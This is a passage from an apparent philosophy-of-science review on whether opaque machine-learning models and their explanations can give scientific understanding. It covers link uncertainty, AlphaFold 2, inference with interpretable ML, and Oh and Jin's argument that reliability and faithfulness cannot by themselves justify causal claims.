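Explainability researchers have recently begun to criticise their own field in similar ways. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. In a sample of 25, its answers matched the researchers' 88 per cent of the time. By the model's count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed new methods, while only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Fifty-six per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11 per cent included user studies.

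They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, the most popular kind, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

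Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The answers are reasonable evidence that people find the methods useful, but poor evidence that the explanations are faithful, because so few respondents could check this.

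Academic attention has meanwhile moved away from feature attribution, which was less common in the 617 papers than work on concepts inside networks. Much of that work uses sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. The position paper finds the same faults in this work, since researchers have not agreed on what counts as a concept, and in some tests sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler techniques at steering a model's behaviour. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) is a personal account of how the position paper came about. Srinivas is not sure that the field has made any quantifiable claims about models that have held up.

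A defender of XAI could point out that deep learning also had successful methods long before it had a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that accuracy scores showed which deep learning methods were improving, whereas XAI has no such measure. They are right about explanation in general, but researchers can already measure success on narrower tasks, such as finding a planted hospital tag or predicting what happens when an input rises.

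## Whether an opaque model can help us understand its subject

An explanation that passes every test in the previous section still describes only the model h, while scientists mostly want to understand f, the process in the world. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they don't have to understand h first, so even a network that nobody can follow could help them learn why people fall ill. In her view, link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits understanding, and scientists can reduce it without learning much about how the model works inside.

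### Schelling's coins

Her argument starts from Schelling's model of segregation, which is not opaque. Two types of coin lie on a board with some empty squares, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours differ from it. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three of them match it and moves if only two do. The board still ends up segregated, although the rule never requires a coin to match most of its neighbours.

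Schelling's model of segregation is easy to understand. But when he published it in 1971, the evidence needed for a how-actually explanation was missing, and only limited evidence appeared about twenty years later. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have been just as easy to understand but would not have explained segregation in any city. Understanding a model is therefore not enough to understand its subject.

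Sullivan also argues that understanding the model in detail is not necessary. Schelling's rule works the same way with coins on a chessboard as in any programming language, and someone who uses it to think about cities doesn't need to know where each coin went. Similarly, if a climate model has to compute 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the program can keep a running product or wait until it reaches 1 before multiplying anything. Both methods give 24, and a climatologist can understand the climate just as well without knowing which one the program uses. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes. She accepts that a model can be too opaque. If we knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones, we couldn't use it to explain anything. But she thinks deep networks are less opaque than that, because their developers know how they trained and tested them, and because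 saliency maps show roughly which parts of an input matter.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody can state the rule a deep network follows. The climatologist knows exactly what the program computes, though not how, and everyone knows the rule in Schelling's model. Knowing that a standard algorithm set a network's weights is a bit like knowing that a competent programmer wrote Schelling's simulation without knowing its rule. Saliency maps would have to supply the missing knowledge of the rule, but some of them hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

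### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan's main evidence is a comparison of three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One, which classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, has a strong link to its subject because dermatologists already decide which moles to biopsy largely by how they look, and much research connects appearance with melanoma. Sullivan concludes that the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs attention, and may reveal new visual signs for researchers to investigate. This holds mainly for white skin, which made up most of the training data.

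Deep Patient, a network from Mount Sinai in New York, has a weaker link to the diseases it predicts. Its developers trained it on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested how well it predicted 78 medical conditions, including schizophrenia. It was more accurate than competing models but oddly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that someone had been tested did little to help predict who would get the disease. For other diseases, then, the network may have relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests rather than on what makes people ill.

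The link is weakest for a network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of two people, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this to support a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial features. But they noted that many of the features the network used reflected grooming and how people take pictures for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Other research also counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of why people's orientations differ, although it shows that orientation can be predicted from such photographs.

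This comparison is convincing evidence that research outside the model matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Testing whether opacity matters would require comparing cases that differ in opacity.

The cases even suggest that opacity does matter. The verdict on the dating-site network depends on knowing that it uses grooming, and the doubts about Deep Patient depend on a guess about what it uses. We can hardly collect evidence connecting a model's features with the world without knowing what those features are. Sullivan doesn't really deny this, and in a later paper she considers the higher-level features behind a model's decisions important, but not its inner details.

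Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, uses a similar distinction from the philosopher Florian Boge. A network is *h-opaque* if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and *w-opaque* if they do not know what it has learned from the data. (The h stands for "how", not for the model h.) Large climate simulations are also h-opaque, and this is harmless in the way Sullivan describes. W-opacity is more serious, because a network might detect a new warning sign of schizophrenia without any doctor knowing what it is. Justin thinks that w-opacity, together with an objection from Räz and Beisbart, defeats Sullivan's argument. On its own, the point about w-opacity looks more like a correction she could accept. Boge and Mosig suspect that she may always have meant networks combined with explanation methods, in which case they largely agree with her.

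### What AlphaFold 2 leaves unexplained

Räz and Beisbart object that Sullivan is right only if "understanding" means something undemanding. As Justin summarises their reply, her examples show networks providing accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and ideas for further research. These help, but a scientist can have all of them and still not know why something happens. Räz and Beisbart even doubt that Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation. Schelling's model describes how a city could become segregated, whereas Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but not how it could arise.

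AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures, is a better test because its link to the evidence is so strong. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for half a century nobody could reliably work out the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2 learned to do it from about 170,000 known structures, and its success led to a Nobel Prize. Yet, as Boge and Mosig point out, it does not supply a mechanism to explain why proteins fold as they do. The science writer Philip Ball, whom they quote, thinks it evades the folding problem rather than solving it.

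Buijsman and Durán cite an example from Perrakis and Sixma. In nature, a single chain of haemoglobin would never fold into its shape on its own, or without haem, the molecule that binds the oxygen. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape correctly without any information about haem, presumably because similar chains in its training data had folded around haem. A biologist can't use the program to find out what the chain would do without haem, because haem is not one of its inputs. A version that included haem might predict this and still not describe the forces that pull the chain into shape.

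According to Räz and Beisbart, the understanding scientists can get directly from such a model is objectual. They learn what protein structures there are and how structure relates to sequence, so they understand proteins better, but they don't learn why any chain folds as it does. This seems right about folding, but a predicted structure can help explain other things. For example, the shapes of two enzymes may explain why a drug fits one and not the other, regardless of how scientists discovered those shapes.

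Sullivan thinks that how much evidence a link needs depends on the question, so she could reply that AlphaFold 2 has a strong link for questions about which shape a protein has and a weak one for questions about why. But more measurements of proteins would not strengthen the weak link unless someone also found out whether anything in the network corresponds to what happens in folding. Sullivan could therefore keep the claim that link uncertainty limits understanding, but she would have to admit that opacity can be one of the reasons for that uncertainty.

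Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the term "link uncertainty" misdescribes the problem. In her view, these models are well grounded in data, but we don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies they detect. She calls this mechanism uncertainty and classes the models as phenomenological, like Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them. AlphaFold 2 fits this description very well, but the dating-site network fits it less well because the data did not establish even the dependency its developers cared about, between sexual orientation and face shape.

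### Looking for an explanation inside a network

A network might still have a mechanism hidden in its weights. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks what it would take for a scientist to benefit from this. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that forecast temperature and three other quantities across the globe. Their developers built almost no meteorological knowledge into them, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model. If such a network correctly predicts a cold day, the question is whether the person who ran it understands why the day is cold.

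Beisbart turns the forecast into an argument, roughly as follows:

1. The atmosphere is now in state x.
2. Its later state depends on its present state in the way that h computes.
3. So it will later be in state y.

Erasmus and colleagues used an argument of much the same form to explain why a network gives a certain output. The argument here is meant to explain the weather, so its second premise has to explain something about air, not just about the network. Beisbart tests the argument against several accounts of explanation and concludes that we can't tell whether it satisfies any of them.

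The deductive-nomological account requires a law of nature, and no physicist would recognise the second premise as one, though it might break down into parts that include a law. A causal account requires causes, and a mechanistic account requires parts of the atmosphere and what they do, but we can usually describe a network only in terms of its nodes and connections. The unificationist account, on which explaining means bringing many facts under a few patterns of argument, looks more promising because one network covers a great range of weather. But the Navier–Stokes equations, which physics-based forecasts use, also apply to many other fluids, while we have no reason to expect a weather network to predict anything but weather.

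A large physics-based forecasting simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could follow, so it is opaque by Humphreys's definition. But its programmers wrote the Navier–Stokes equations into it, so they know that it contains laws. This supports Sullivan's view that this sort of opacity is not the obstacle to understanding. Beisbart argues that link uncertainty isn't the obstacle either, because strong evidence that a network tracks correlations correctly doesn't show that it contains an explanation. He thinks we lack a description of what the network does in terms of its subject.

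Even if a network contains the right explanation, a scientist has explanatory understanding only if she accepts that explanation, has good reason to accept it, and can work out from it what would happen in slightly different circumstances. Beisbart compares a scientist who has only the network to someone who trusts, perhaps with good reason, that Berta knows where the party is, but who doesn't know where it is himself. A forecaster with long experience of a network might learn to anticipate its outputs. Beisbart would count this as some objectual understanding of the weather, but not as explanatory understanding, since the forecaster still has no explanation to reason from.

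Lemos and colleagues did find an explanation inside a network. They trained it on observations of orbits in the solar system, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, and found that the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws and had designed the network so that certain connections stood for forces. That describes the method fairly but understates the result, since the researchers recovered the law of gravitation and the masses of the planets without building them in. The example does not, however, support the view that a network can explain while it stays opaque, because the explanation became available only when the researchers looked inside.

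### Getting causes from correlations

Srećković and her co-authors are pessimistic for the more general reason that machine learning finds correlations and not causes. Buijsman and Durán report that the group distinguishes explaining how a model reaches a prediction from explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Opacity makes the prediction hard to explain, but the phenomenon goes unexplained mainly because the model does not identify causes. Like a deep network, an ordinary regression with two terms only summarises correlations, yet researchers routinely use regressions to look for causes, with the help of experiments or of assumptions from outside the data.

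Beisbart discusses an example from Knüsel and Baumberger, who used a random forest that had learned how monthly global temperatures vary with changes in the planet's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the changes due to human greenhouse-gas emissions were included. Under John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a factor is at least part of the cause of an effect if removing it alone makes the effect disappear. So the model gives some reason to think that human emissions are partly responsible for the warming, and researchers can see this without looking inside the model.

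This supports Sullivan better than her own examples do. But Mill's method works only if other causes stay the same when the factor changes, and Beisbart points out that researchers can be sure of this only if they already know a lot about the correct explanation. The two instruments do not meet this condition, because whatever raises x2 in the world also raises x1.

Beisbart adds that a partial cause is far from a full explanation. That is true, but understanding comes in degrees, and a person who learns that human emissions are warming the planet has learned part of why it is warming. The example is limited, however, because we already knew this from climate physics.

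An accurate correlation may not be the one a user needs. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* discusses a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, and in a sense they were, because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. A doctor who took the rating as advice might have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low. The correlation was real, but it described how patients fare with treatment, and a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know how they would fare without it.

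Sullivan's article replies to Shech and Tamir's *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (2023), which distinguishes two ways in which a link can fail. In an empirical failure, there is too little evidence connecting the model with the world. In a representational failure, the data or the model represent something other than what the researchers had in mind, as with the pneumonia network. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction but is less happy with another, between details of a model that are mere implementation, like the colour of the ink on a map, and details that bear on its subject, like which stations a subway line connects. She says that which details are irrelevant always depends on what someone wants to understand. The programming language makes no difference to what a model can teach us about disease, but it may matter to an engineer who wants to know why the program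 keeps crashing.

Räz and Beisbart also disagree with Sullivan about what these models help us to understand. According to Sullivan, their hypothesis is that the models help us understand relationships among the features in the data, and that we should not expect a model to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan answers that scientists use those relationships to find possible explanations, which other research then has to confirm. This is a sensible account of how scientists might use a network, but on this account the network only helps to suggest hypotheses, and Räz and Beisbart never denied that it could.

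### Representing without resembling

Some philosophers have a more basic doubt. They think a model can't teach us about something it doesn't represent, and that deep networks are nothing like the things they are about. The melanoma network, for example, works on photographs that its developers shrank to 299 by 299 pixels and turned into arrays of red, green and blue values. Shech and Tamir suggest that such changes can make a network represent its subject less well. Sullivan replies in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that this assumes a model represents something by resembling it, and that we need not accept the assumption.

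She prefers James Nguyen's account, on which a model represents its subject if there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the subject. A photograph of Barack Obama with the colours inverted looks less like him than an ordinary photograph does, but it contains the same information for anyone who knows how to invert the colours back. Similarly, although Schelling's board is nothing like a city, we can translate "the board always ends up segregated" into "a city whose residents have weak preferences of this kind is susceptible to segregation". A finding that the melanoma network relied on certain patches of pigment could likewise become the claim that such patches may be a sign of melanoma.

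Sullivan therefore thinks networks function like toy models, despite their size, because both contain many distortions and still refer to something real. Not all of her examples of distortion are convincing. She says a fully connected network, in which every unit receives signals from all the units in the layer before, assumes that its inputs are causally independent. More accurately, such a network builds in no particular dependence, and training can exploit whatever dependence the data contain. For example, the subtraction x1 − x2 recovers z only because both inputs contain the same noise.

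Nguyen's account works well for the shrunken photographs because we know how the developers shrank them. It helps less with the rest of the network, where we would still need to find the key. Someone has to find out which features the network uses, probably with one of the explanation methods whose failures the previous section described, and then connect those features with the skin. Sullivan, who set out to show that opacity is not what limits understanding, concedes that the key may be unknown and that opacity may matter in such cases.

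She suggests that readers who don't like Nguyen's account leave representation aside and ask whether the model's distortions are harmless for the purpose at hand. On this view, an opaque model fails to give understanding when its idealizations fail. She doesn't yet say what counts as such a failure in a model, but the tests she has proposed for explanations would be an obvious place to start.

### Beyond the training data

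In 2021, Suzanne Kawamleh argued that the lack of representation also makes predictions less reliable. Her example is a network that Rasp and colleagues built in 2018 to replace the slow convection component of a climate model. The network learned from the output of a detailed physical simulation and did very well on test data, but it failed at sea-surface temperatures more than 4 kelvin above those in its training data. Rasp and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely. Buijsman and Durán report that Kawamleh thought the underlying cause was that the network had learned correlations without representing the processes behind them. She also found no machine-learning model that had generalized on this task.

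AlphaFold 2 may succeed partly because it doesn't have to generalize in this way. Buijsman and Durán quote Skolnick and colleagues, who think it works because the library of known structures for single protein domains is essentially complete. A new protein is therefore rarely very different from everything in the training data.

Kawamleh's evidence is about networks from 2021 and earlier, so it does not establish that the 4-kelvin limit applies to learned climate models in general. Learned weather models have improved a great deal since then, and Beisbart cites one from 2024 that outperformed traditional computer models. But these models forecast weather in a climate much like that of their training data, so their success does not show how a network would perform in a much warmer one.

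Her argument of principle is partly right. Suppose we train a model on readings from the two instruments with z between −3 and 3. If we allow only linear functions, training will arrive at x1 − x2, which is also correct when z is 100. If we allow any function, training may arrive at one that fits the same readings perfectly but gives nonsense when z is 100. So a model that generalizes needs some constraint that the training data do not provide. But that constraint can be a restriction on the form of the function, such as linearity, and need not be an explicit description of the process.

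People who know the process can also tell when to stop trusting the model. Even x1 − x2 will go wrong if the two instruments stop sharing the same noise, and a technician who knows how they work can anticipate this. Similarly, if the British navy had known about vitamin C, it could have anticipated that boiling lemon juice would make it less effective against scurvy.

### Better prediction without better understanding

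Justin's own case for pessimism comes from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who writes about neuroscience. Justin describes two of the experiments she compares. In 1986 Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded the activity of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex while it reached for one of eight buttons. They used a simple formula to turn each neuron's activity into an arrow in three-dimensional space, then added the arrows together. The direction of the total closely matched the direction of the monkey's arm movement. The researchers had themselves chosen which information about the neurons to use, so the match was some evidence that this information mattered.

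In 2012 Sussillo and colleagues had two monkeys move a cursor on a screen using signals from electrodes in their brains. The monkeys did this much better when a neural network translated the signals than when a mathematical model similar to the 1986 one did. But nobody could say what the network had learned about the signals, so according to Justin it did not give scientists a better understanding of the motor cortex. Chirimuuta concludes that accurate prediction in this field used to come with understanding but no longer always does. Justin thinks the point applies to other sciences too, although he allows that explanation methods can extract some information from a network.

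The contrast is real but less one-sided than he suggests. The 1986 formula showed only that the sum of the arrows correlates with the movement, not that the brain adds them up, so it also had considerable link uncertainty. And neuroscientists can learn from the network's better performance that the signals contain usable information about movement that the simpler model misses. To learn what that information is, they would have to extract it from the network.

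## From a faithful explanation to a claim about nature

Extracting that information means finding out what the network has learned, which is different from finding out how it works. Florian Boge calls not knowing the first w-opacity and not knowing the second h-opacity, and he thinks scientists can sometimes remove one without removing the other. For example, neuroscientists might discover that a network relies on the timing of certain signals without knowing what its layers do with that timing. Optimists can use this distinction, because someone who studies the brain rather than the network mostly needs to know what the network has learned.

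Boge and Mosig draw a similar distinction between narrow and broad XAI. Narrow XAI covers how a system works, and broad XAI also covers what the system has learned about the world. LIME can serve either purpose. Research on how much information each layer of a network keeps during training is XAI only in the narrow sense, since it may explain how networks learn to generalise but not what they learn about the world.

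### Removing a quantity from the data

Boge and Mosig's example of XAI in only the broad sense comes from particle physics. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, trained networks on simulated proton collisions that each produced an electron and a positron. In some collisions the pair came from a hypothetical heavy particle (the signal), and in the rest from a photon (the background). The networks received only the energies and momenta of the electron and positron. Physicists can combine these numbers into a quantity called the invariant mass, which clusters around the heavy particle's mass in the signal but not in the background.

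To find out whether the networks' success depended on this quantity, Chang and colleagues removed it from the data. They gave each collision a weight inversely proportional to how common its invariant mass was among collisions of the same type. If one mass was 50 times as common as another, each collision with the more common mass counted a fiftieth as much. All masses were then equally common in both the signal and the background, so the mass could no longer help tell them apart. They call this weighting data planing, after the way woodworkers smooth a surface. They then trained new networks on the weighted data.

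The score is the probability that a network ranks a random signal collision above a random background collision, and guessing gives 0.5. Removing the mass lowered the score from 0.989 to 0.494, so nothing else in the data separated the two types. For another version of the particle, a network without hidden layers still scored 0.627 without the mass. Removing a second quantity, which compares the directions of the electron and the positron, lowered that score to 0.524.

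Chang and colleagues also added the mass as an extra input. This hardly helped the deep network, which suggests that it was already computing something equivalent from the energies and momenta.

Boge and Mosig say the procedure explained which information the model was exploiting, though not how. Strictly, it shows which information the data contain, because the networks that failed were new ones. That is enough for a physicist who wants to learn about the collisions. A more serious limitation is that someone has to think of the right quantity to test. Take the two instruments, with readings x1 = z + d and x2 = d, and suppose z is always +1 or −1. Planing away x1 alone or x2 alone would not hurt a new network, because it could still subtract x2 from x1. The information is in the difference between the readings, and the procedure would not reveal this to anyone who had not already thought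 of testing the difference. In the physics experiment, the researchers knew from theory which quantities to try.

### Three paths to understanding

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that explaining a model is only the immediate aim of XAI. The ultimate aim depends on where people use it. In a hospital it may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment, and in a court it may be to establish who is responsible for a decision. Boge thinks that in science the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena, and that three paths lead from machine learning to that goal.

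Scientists can use XAI to learn how a model makes its predictions and then apply that method themselves. They might learn, for example, that the model relies on a feature nobody had thought relevant. They can also use XAI to find out which variables matter and then build a separate, explanatory model that makes the same predictions. One example of this second approach is the symbolic regression that recovered Newton's law from a network trained on planetary orbits. Boge warns that such successes have come on well-understood data and may be much harder to repeat on data that nobody yet understands.

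Scientists can also skip XAI and learn directly from the predictions, as Sullivan proposes. Boge considers this approach valuable but expects it to provide significantly weaker understanding, because it usually doesn't provide an explanation.

AlphaFold 2 shows how much the paths that use XAI depend on knowledge from elsewhere. Boge and Mosig cite evidence that the network learned part of the physics that determines which shapes a protein can take, so reading out its internal activity might help narrow down theories of folding. They also describe work by Guo and colleagues on the confidence score that AlphaFold 2 gives each part of a predicted structure. Interpreted as a measure of that part's flexibility, the score provides information about how the protein moves. But Guo and colleagues could show this only by comparing the scores with simulations of moving proteins, because nothing in the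 network indicates that low confidence means high flexibility.

### Questions about the data

Boge's paths do not show how a scientist could tell whether a particular inference from a model to the world is sound. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed answer, which covers claims about statistical associations.

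Freiesleben and colleagues begin by explaining why scientists can read older models directly. In Newton's model of two bodies that attract each other, every symbol stands for something, such as a mass or a distance. The parts of a neural network rarely correspond to anything so definite. One unit in an image classifier, for example, responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They therefore give up on interpreting the parts and treat only the whole model as a representation. What it represents depends on how its developers trained it. A model trained to minimise squared errors approximates the average outcome for cases with given inputs, while one trained to minimise absolute errors approximates the median.

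Their running example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who has real data on students in Portuguese schools and wants to know how language skills relate to skills in mathematics. Grades run from 0 to 20. She fits a linear equation and finds that each extra point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 extra points in maths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the recorded features, such as age and parents' education, predicts much better, cutting the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its parameters describes the relation between the two grades as the 0.77 does.

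Laura starts by turning her question into a quantity that the data distribution determines, namely the average maths grade among students with a given Portuguese grade. She then has to show that an ideal model would answer it. The ideal model m gives the average maths grade among students who share *all* the recorded features X. That is more specific than she needs, but she can average its predictions over the students who have the Portuguese grade in question:

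E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P],

where Y is the maths grade and P the Portuguese grade. Suppose the only other feature is whether a student's parents went to university. Among students with a 15 in Portuguese, three quarters have such parents, and the model predicts a maths grade of 14 for them and 10 for the rest. The answer for a Portuguese grade of 15 is then 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13.

If a question fails this test, even a perfect network could not help answer it, so there is no point in trying with a real one. If it passes, Laura can replace the ideal model with her trained network and do the averaging on her data. Few students have exactly the same grade, so she adds copies of each student's record with the Portuguese grade raised or lowered by up to three points. She justifies this by arguing that students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently.

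The last step is to report the uncertainty. Some of it comes from averaging over a limited number of students, and the rest from the difference between her network and the ideal one. She estimates both by repeating the procedure on resampled data, and most of the uncertainty turns out to come from the network. Between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17, the predicted maths grade rises clearly and the confidence intervals are narrow. Outside that range there are few students, and the true average could be far from her estimate.

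This is much better than a bar chart without error bars, but it assumes that the students in the data are independent draws from the population Laura wants to describe, that the network predicts well, and that the artificial students are realistic. Many common methods produce unrealistic students because they alter inputs separately. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this in an audit of the model, but not when a scientist wants to learn about the world.

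Another assumption, which is impossible to test, is that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that the networks it would produce from many different training sets average out to the ideal model. The confidence intervals for the network's errors are correct only if this holds. If maths grades drop sharply at some point and the algorithm always smooths such drops away, every retrained network will make the same mistake, and Laura will get a narrow interval around a wrong value.

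Laura probably doesn't need a network, since she could average the maths grades in her records. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their approach mainly for cases where the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future.

### Why causal claims need more

Laura cannot tell from her result whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Freiesleben and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to explain why. The bottom rung is associations, the middle rung is the effects of interventions, and the top rung is counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular student would have done better in maths if she had received tutoring as a child. Ordinary supervised learning captures only associations. An explanation of the model may correctly show that changing an input changes the prediction, but the same change would not necessarily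 affect the student.

The simplified school illustrates the difference. Suppose only a quarter of students with a 9 in Portuguese have parents who went to university, and the model predicts a maths grade of 12 for them and 8 for the rest. The average prediction is then 9, which is 4 points below the average of 13 for students with a 15 in Portuguese. But students with better Portuguese grades also more often have university-educated parents, who may improve both grades. If half of all students have such parents, Laura can use that proportion at both Portuguese grades. The average prediction becomes (14 + 10)/2 = 12 for students with a 15 and (12 + 8)/2 = 10 for those with a 9, so the gap shrinks to 2 points.

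Averaging over everyone in this way produces a partial dependence plot. The 2 points are a causal effect only if parental education accounts for every non-causal connection between the two grades. If a love of reading also improves both grades, the estimate is wrong, and researchers cannot detect the error from the model if nobody recorded who loves reading. So an explanation of an ordinary predictive model can sometimes support a causal claim, but only when combined with causal assumptions from outside the model. Experimental data can replace some of those assumptions.

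### Oh and Jin's argument

A natural hope is that this reliance on outside knowledge will fade as models and explanations get better. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it will not, even if both become perfect. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Reliability is a matter of whether the model's outputs match what happens in the world.
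2. Faithfulness is a matter of whether the explanation matches the model.
3. Neither comparison takes into account how the phenomenon itself is organised.
4. So a model that works as the phenomenon works and a model that works quite differently could both be perfectly reliable and have perfectly faithful explanations.
5. So reliability and faithfulness do not, by themselves, justify a claim about how the phenomenon is organised.

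They use "organisation", or "structure", to mean causes, mechanisms and counterfactual relations, as opposed to regularities that only help with prediction. Laura's conclusion about grades was only about a regularity, so the argument does not conflict with it.

A simple example makes the fourth step plausible. A shop assistant builds a triangular display of cans, with one can in the top row, two in the next and so on. A model that computes n(n + 1)/2 predicts the number of cans in a display of n rows without error, and a faithful explanation of the model will include a multiplication and a division by two. But the assistant built the display by putting down one row after another, without multiplying or dividing.

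Oh and Jin support the argument with a series of cases in which the model's success extends progressively further. They start with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label a patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches, so the maps were right about this. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

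Testing at new hospitals exposes a false clue only if the clue stops working there. Oh and Jin therefore consider the way staff position patients for the X-ray, which might correlate with the diagnosis everywhere anyone can test. A network that relies on the positioning would then make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and ordinary testing could not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would help. Researchers could create one by editing an existing image, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they need to know something about disease and hospitals that is not in the network.

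The cans example shows that, even without any false clue, a model can be right about every case and still work differently from the phenomenon. A scientist whose model happens to have the right structure will believe something true, but in Oh and Jin's view only by luck, because she would have had the same evidence for a model with the wrong structure.

This last claim seems too strong. Evidence can support a belief even if it sometimes turns up when the belief is false, as a positive medical test does. Suppose a tenth of the models that researchers might train share the phenomenon's structure, and all of these predict perfectly, while only a third of the others do. Out of 100 models, 10 then predict perfectly with the right structure and 30 with a different one. Perfect prediction raises the probability of the right structure from 10 to 25 per cent, which is some support, though not enough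 to justify the belief. Oh and Jin could fairly reply that a tenth and a third are themselves assumptions from outside. So reliability and faithfulness still do not suffice *on their own*, but they can count as evidence.

Oh and Jin also consider the objection that researchers could build causal knowledge into a model, so that it could only learn functions with the right organisation. They agree that a faithful explanation of such a model might describe the phenomenon correctly, but reply that the researchers would have put that part of the structure in themselves, and that the model could still carry out each step in its own way. This is true, but researchers who build in the general form of a process may still learn details they did not know, as those who recovered the law of gravitation did.

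### Strong and weak readings

On what Oh and Jin call the strong reading, a faithful explanation of a reliable model shows how the phenomenon actually works. They argue that reliability and faithfulness alone can't support this conclusion, though they don't rule out that other evidence might. On the weak reading, the explanation provides only how-possibly explanations, hypotheses worth testing or some objectual understanding of the subject. They accept this reading on the condition that a hypothesis has some support from existing theory, similar systems or a possible test before scientists take it seriously. Without that condition, a marker on an X-ray would be as good a basis for a hypothesis about the disease as a shadow on the lung.

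Few philosophers explicitly defend the strong reading. Boge and Mosig say that XAI outputs help only as part of a wider research process. Oh and Jin themselves observe that a scientist would not publish a claim about a mechanism on the basis of an attribution alone. The argument still applies, because researchers usually move from claims about the model to claims about the world implicitly. Freiesleben and colleagues report that researchers who use these methods to study crop yields, personality or rainfall know they are describing a model, yet often imply that their findings also hold for the world.

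Two years earlier, Oh had defended post-hoc methods against critics such as Rudin, using two principles. *Mediated understanding* holds that scientific knowledge comes from the interplay of a model's behaviour, interpretation methods, field knowledge and empirical tests. *Bounded factivity* holds that an explanation can be partly false and still valuable, provided its users acknowledge where it simplifies. Oh's only detailed case was a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of their networks highlighted fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the association statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass.

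The later paper keeps most of this. It still allows explanations to suggest hypotheses and relies on idealization and objectual understanding to show that imperfect explanations can be worth having. But it gives explanations less credit. Oh called explanation "our primary epistemic window" on complex phenomena in 2024, whereas Oh and Jin say in 2026 that a scientist who treats an explanation as a window onto the phenomenon mistakes a description of the model for a justified claim about the world.

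The two positions are closer than this suggests, since the earlier paper had already made empirical testing a condition. In the diabetes study, the researchers used the explanation to decide what to measure, and the distance measurements are the evidence about the pancreas. Both papers also leave open the hardest practical question, which is how to tell whether their standards have been met. Oh admitted in 2024 that bounded factivity had no measurable criteria, and Oh and Jin do not say what counts as good corroboration.

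### When an input only cancels noise

The two instruments are a simpler test of Oh and Jin's argument than their own cases. The model h = x1 − x2 is perfectly reliable and its weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, yet x2 records only noise.

Now suppose a shop's weekly profit is its takings minus its costs, and that takings and costs vary independently. A model that predicts profit will be the same function, x1 − x2, with the same perfect scores. But here x2 is a real cause of the outcome, since higher costs reduce profit. Identical models with identical explanations can therefore describe quite different situations, even without a hidden mechanism. Haufe and colleagues make the general point that weights which cancel noise in one dataset would combine separate pieces of information in another.

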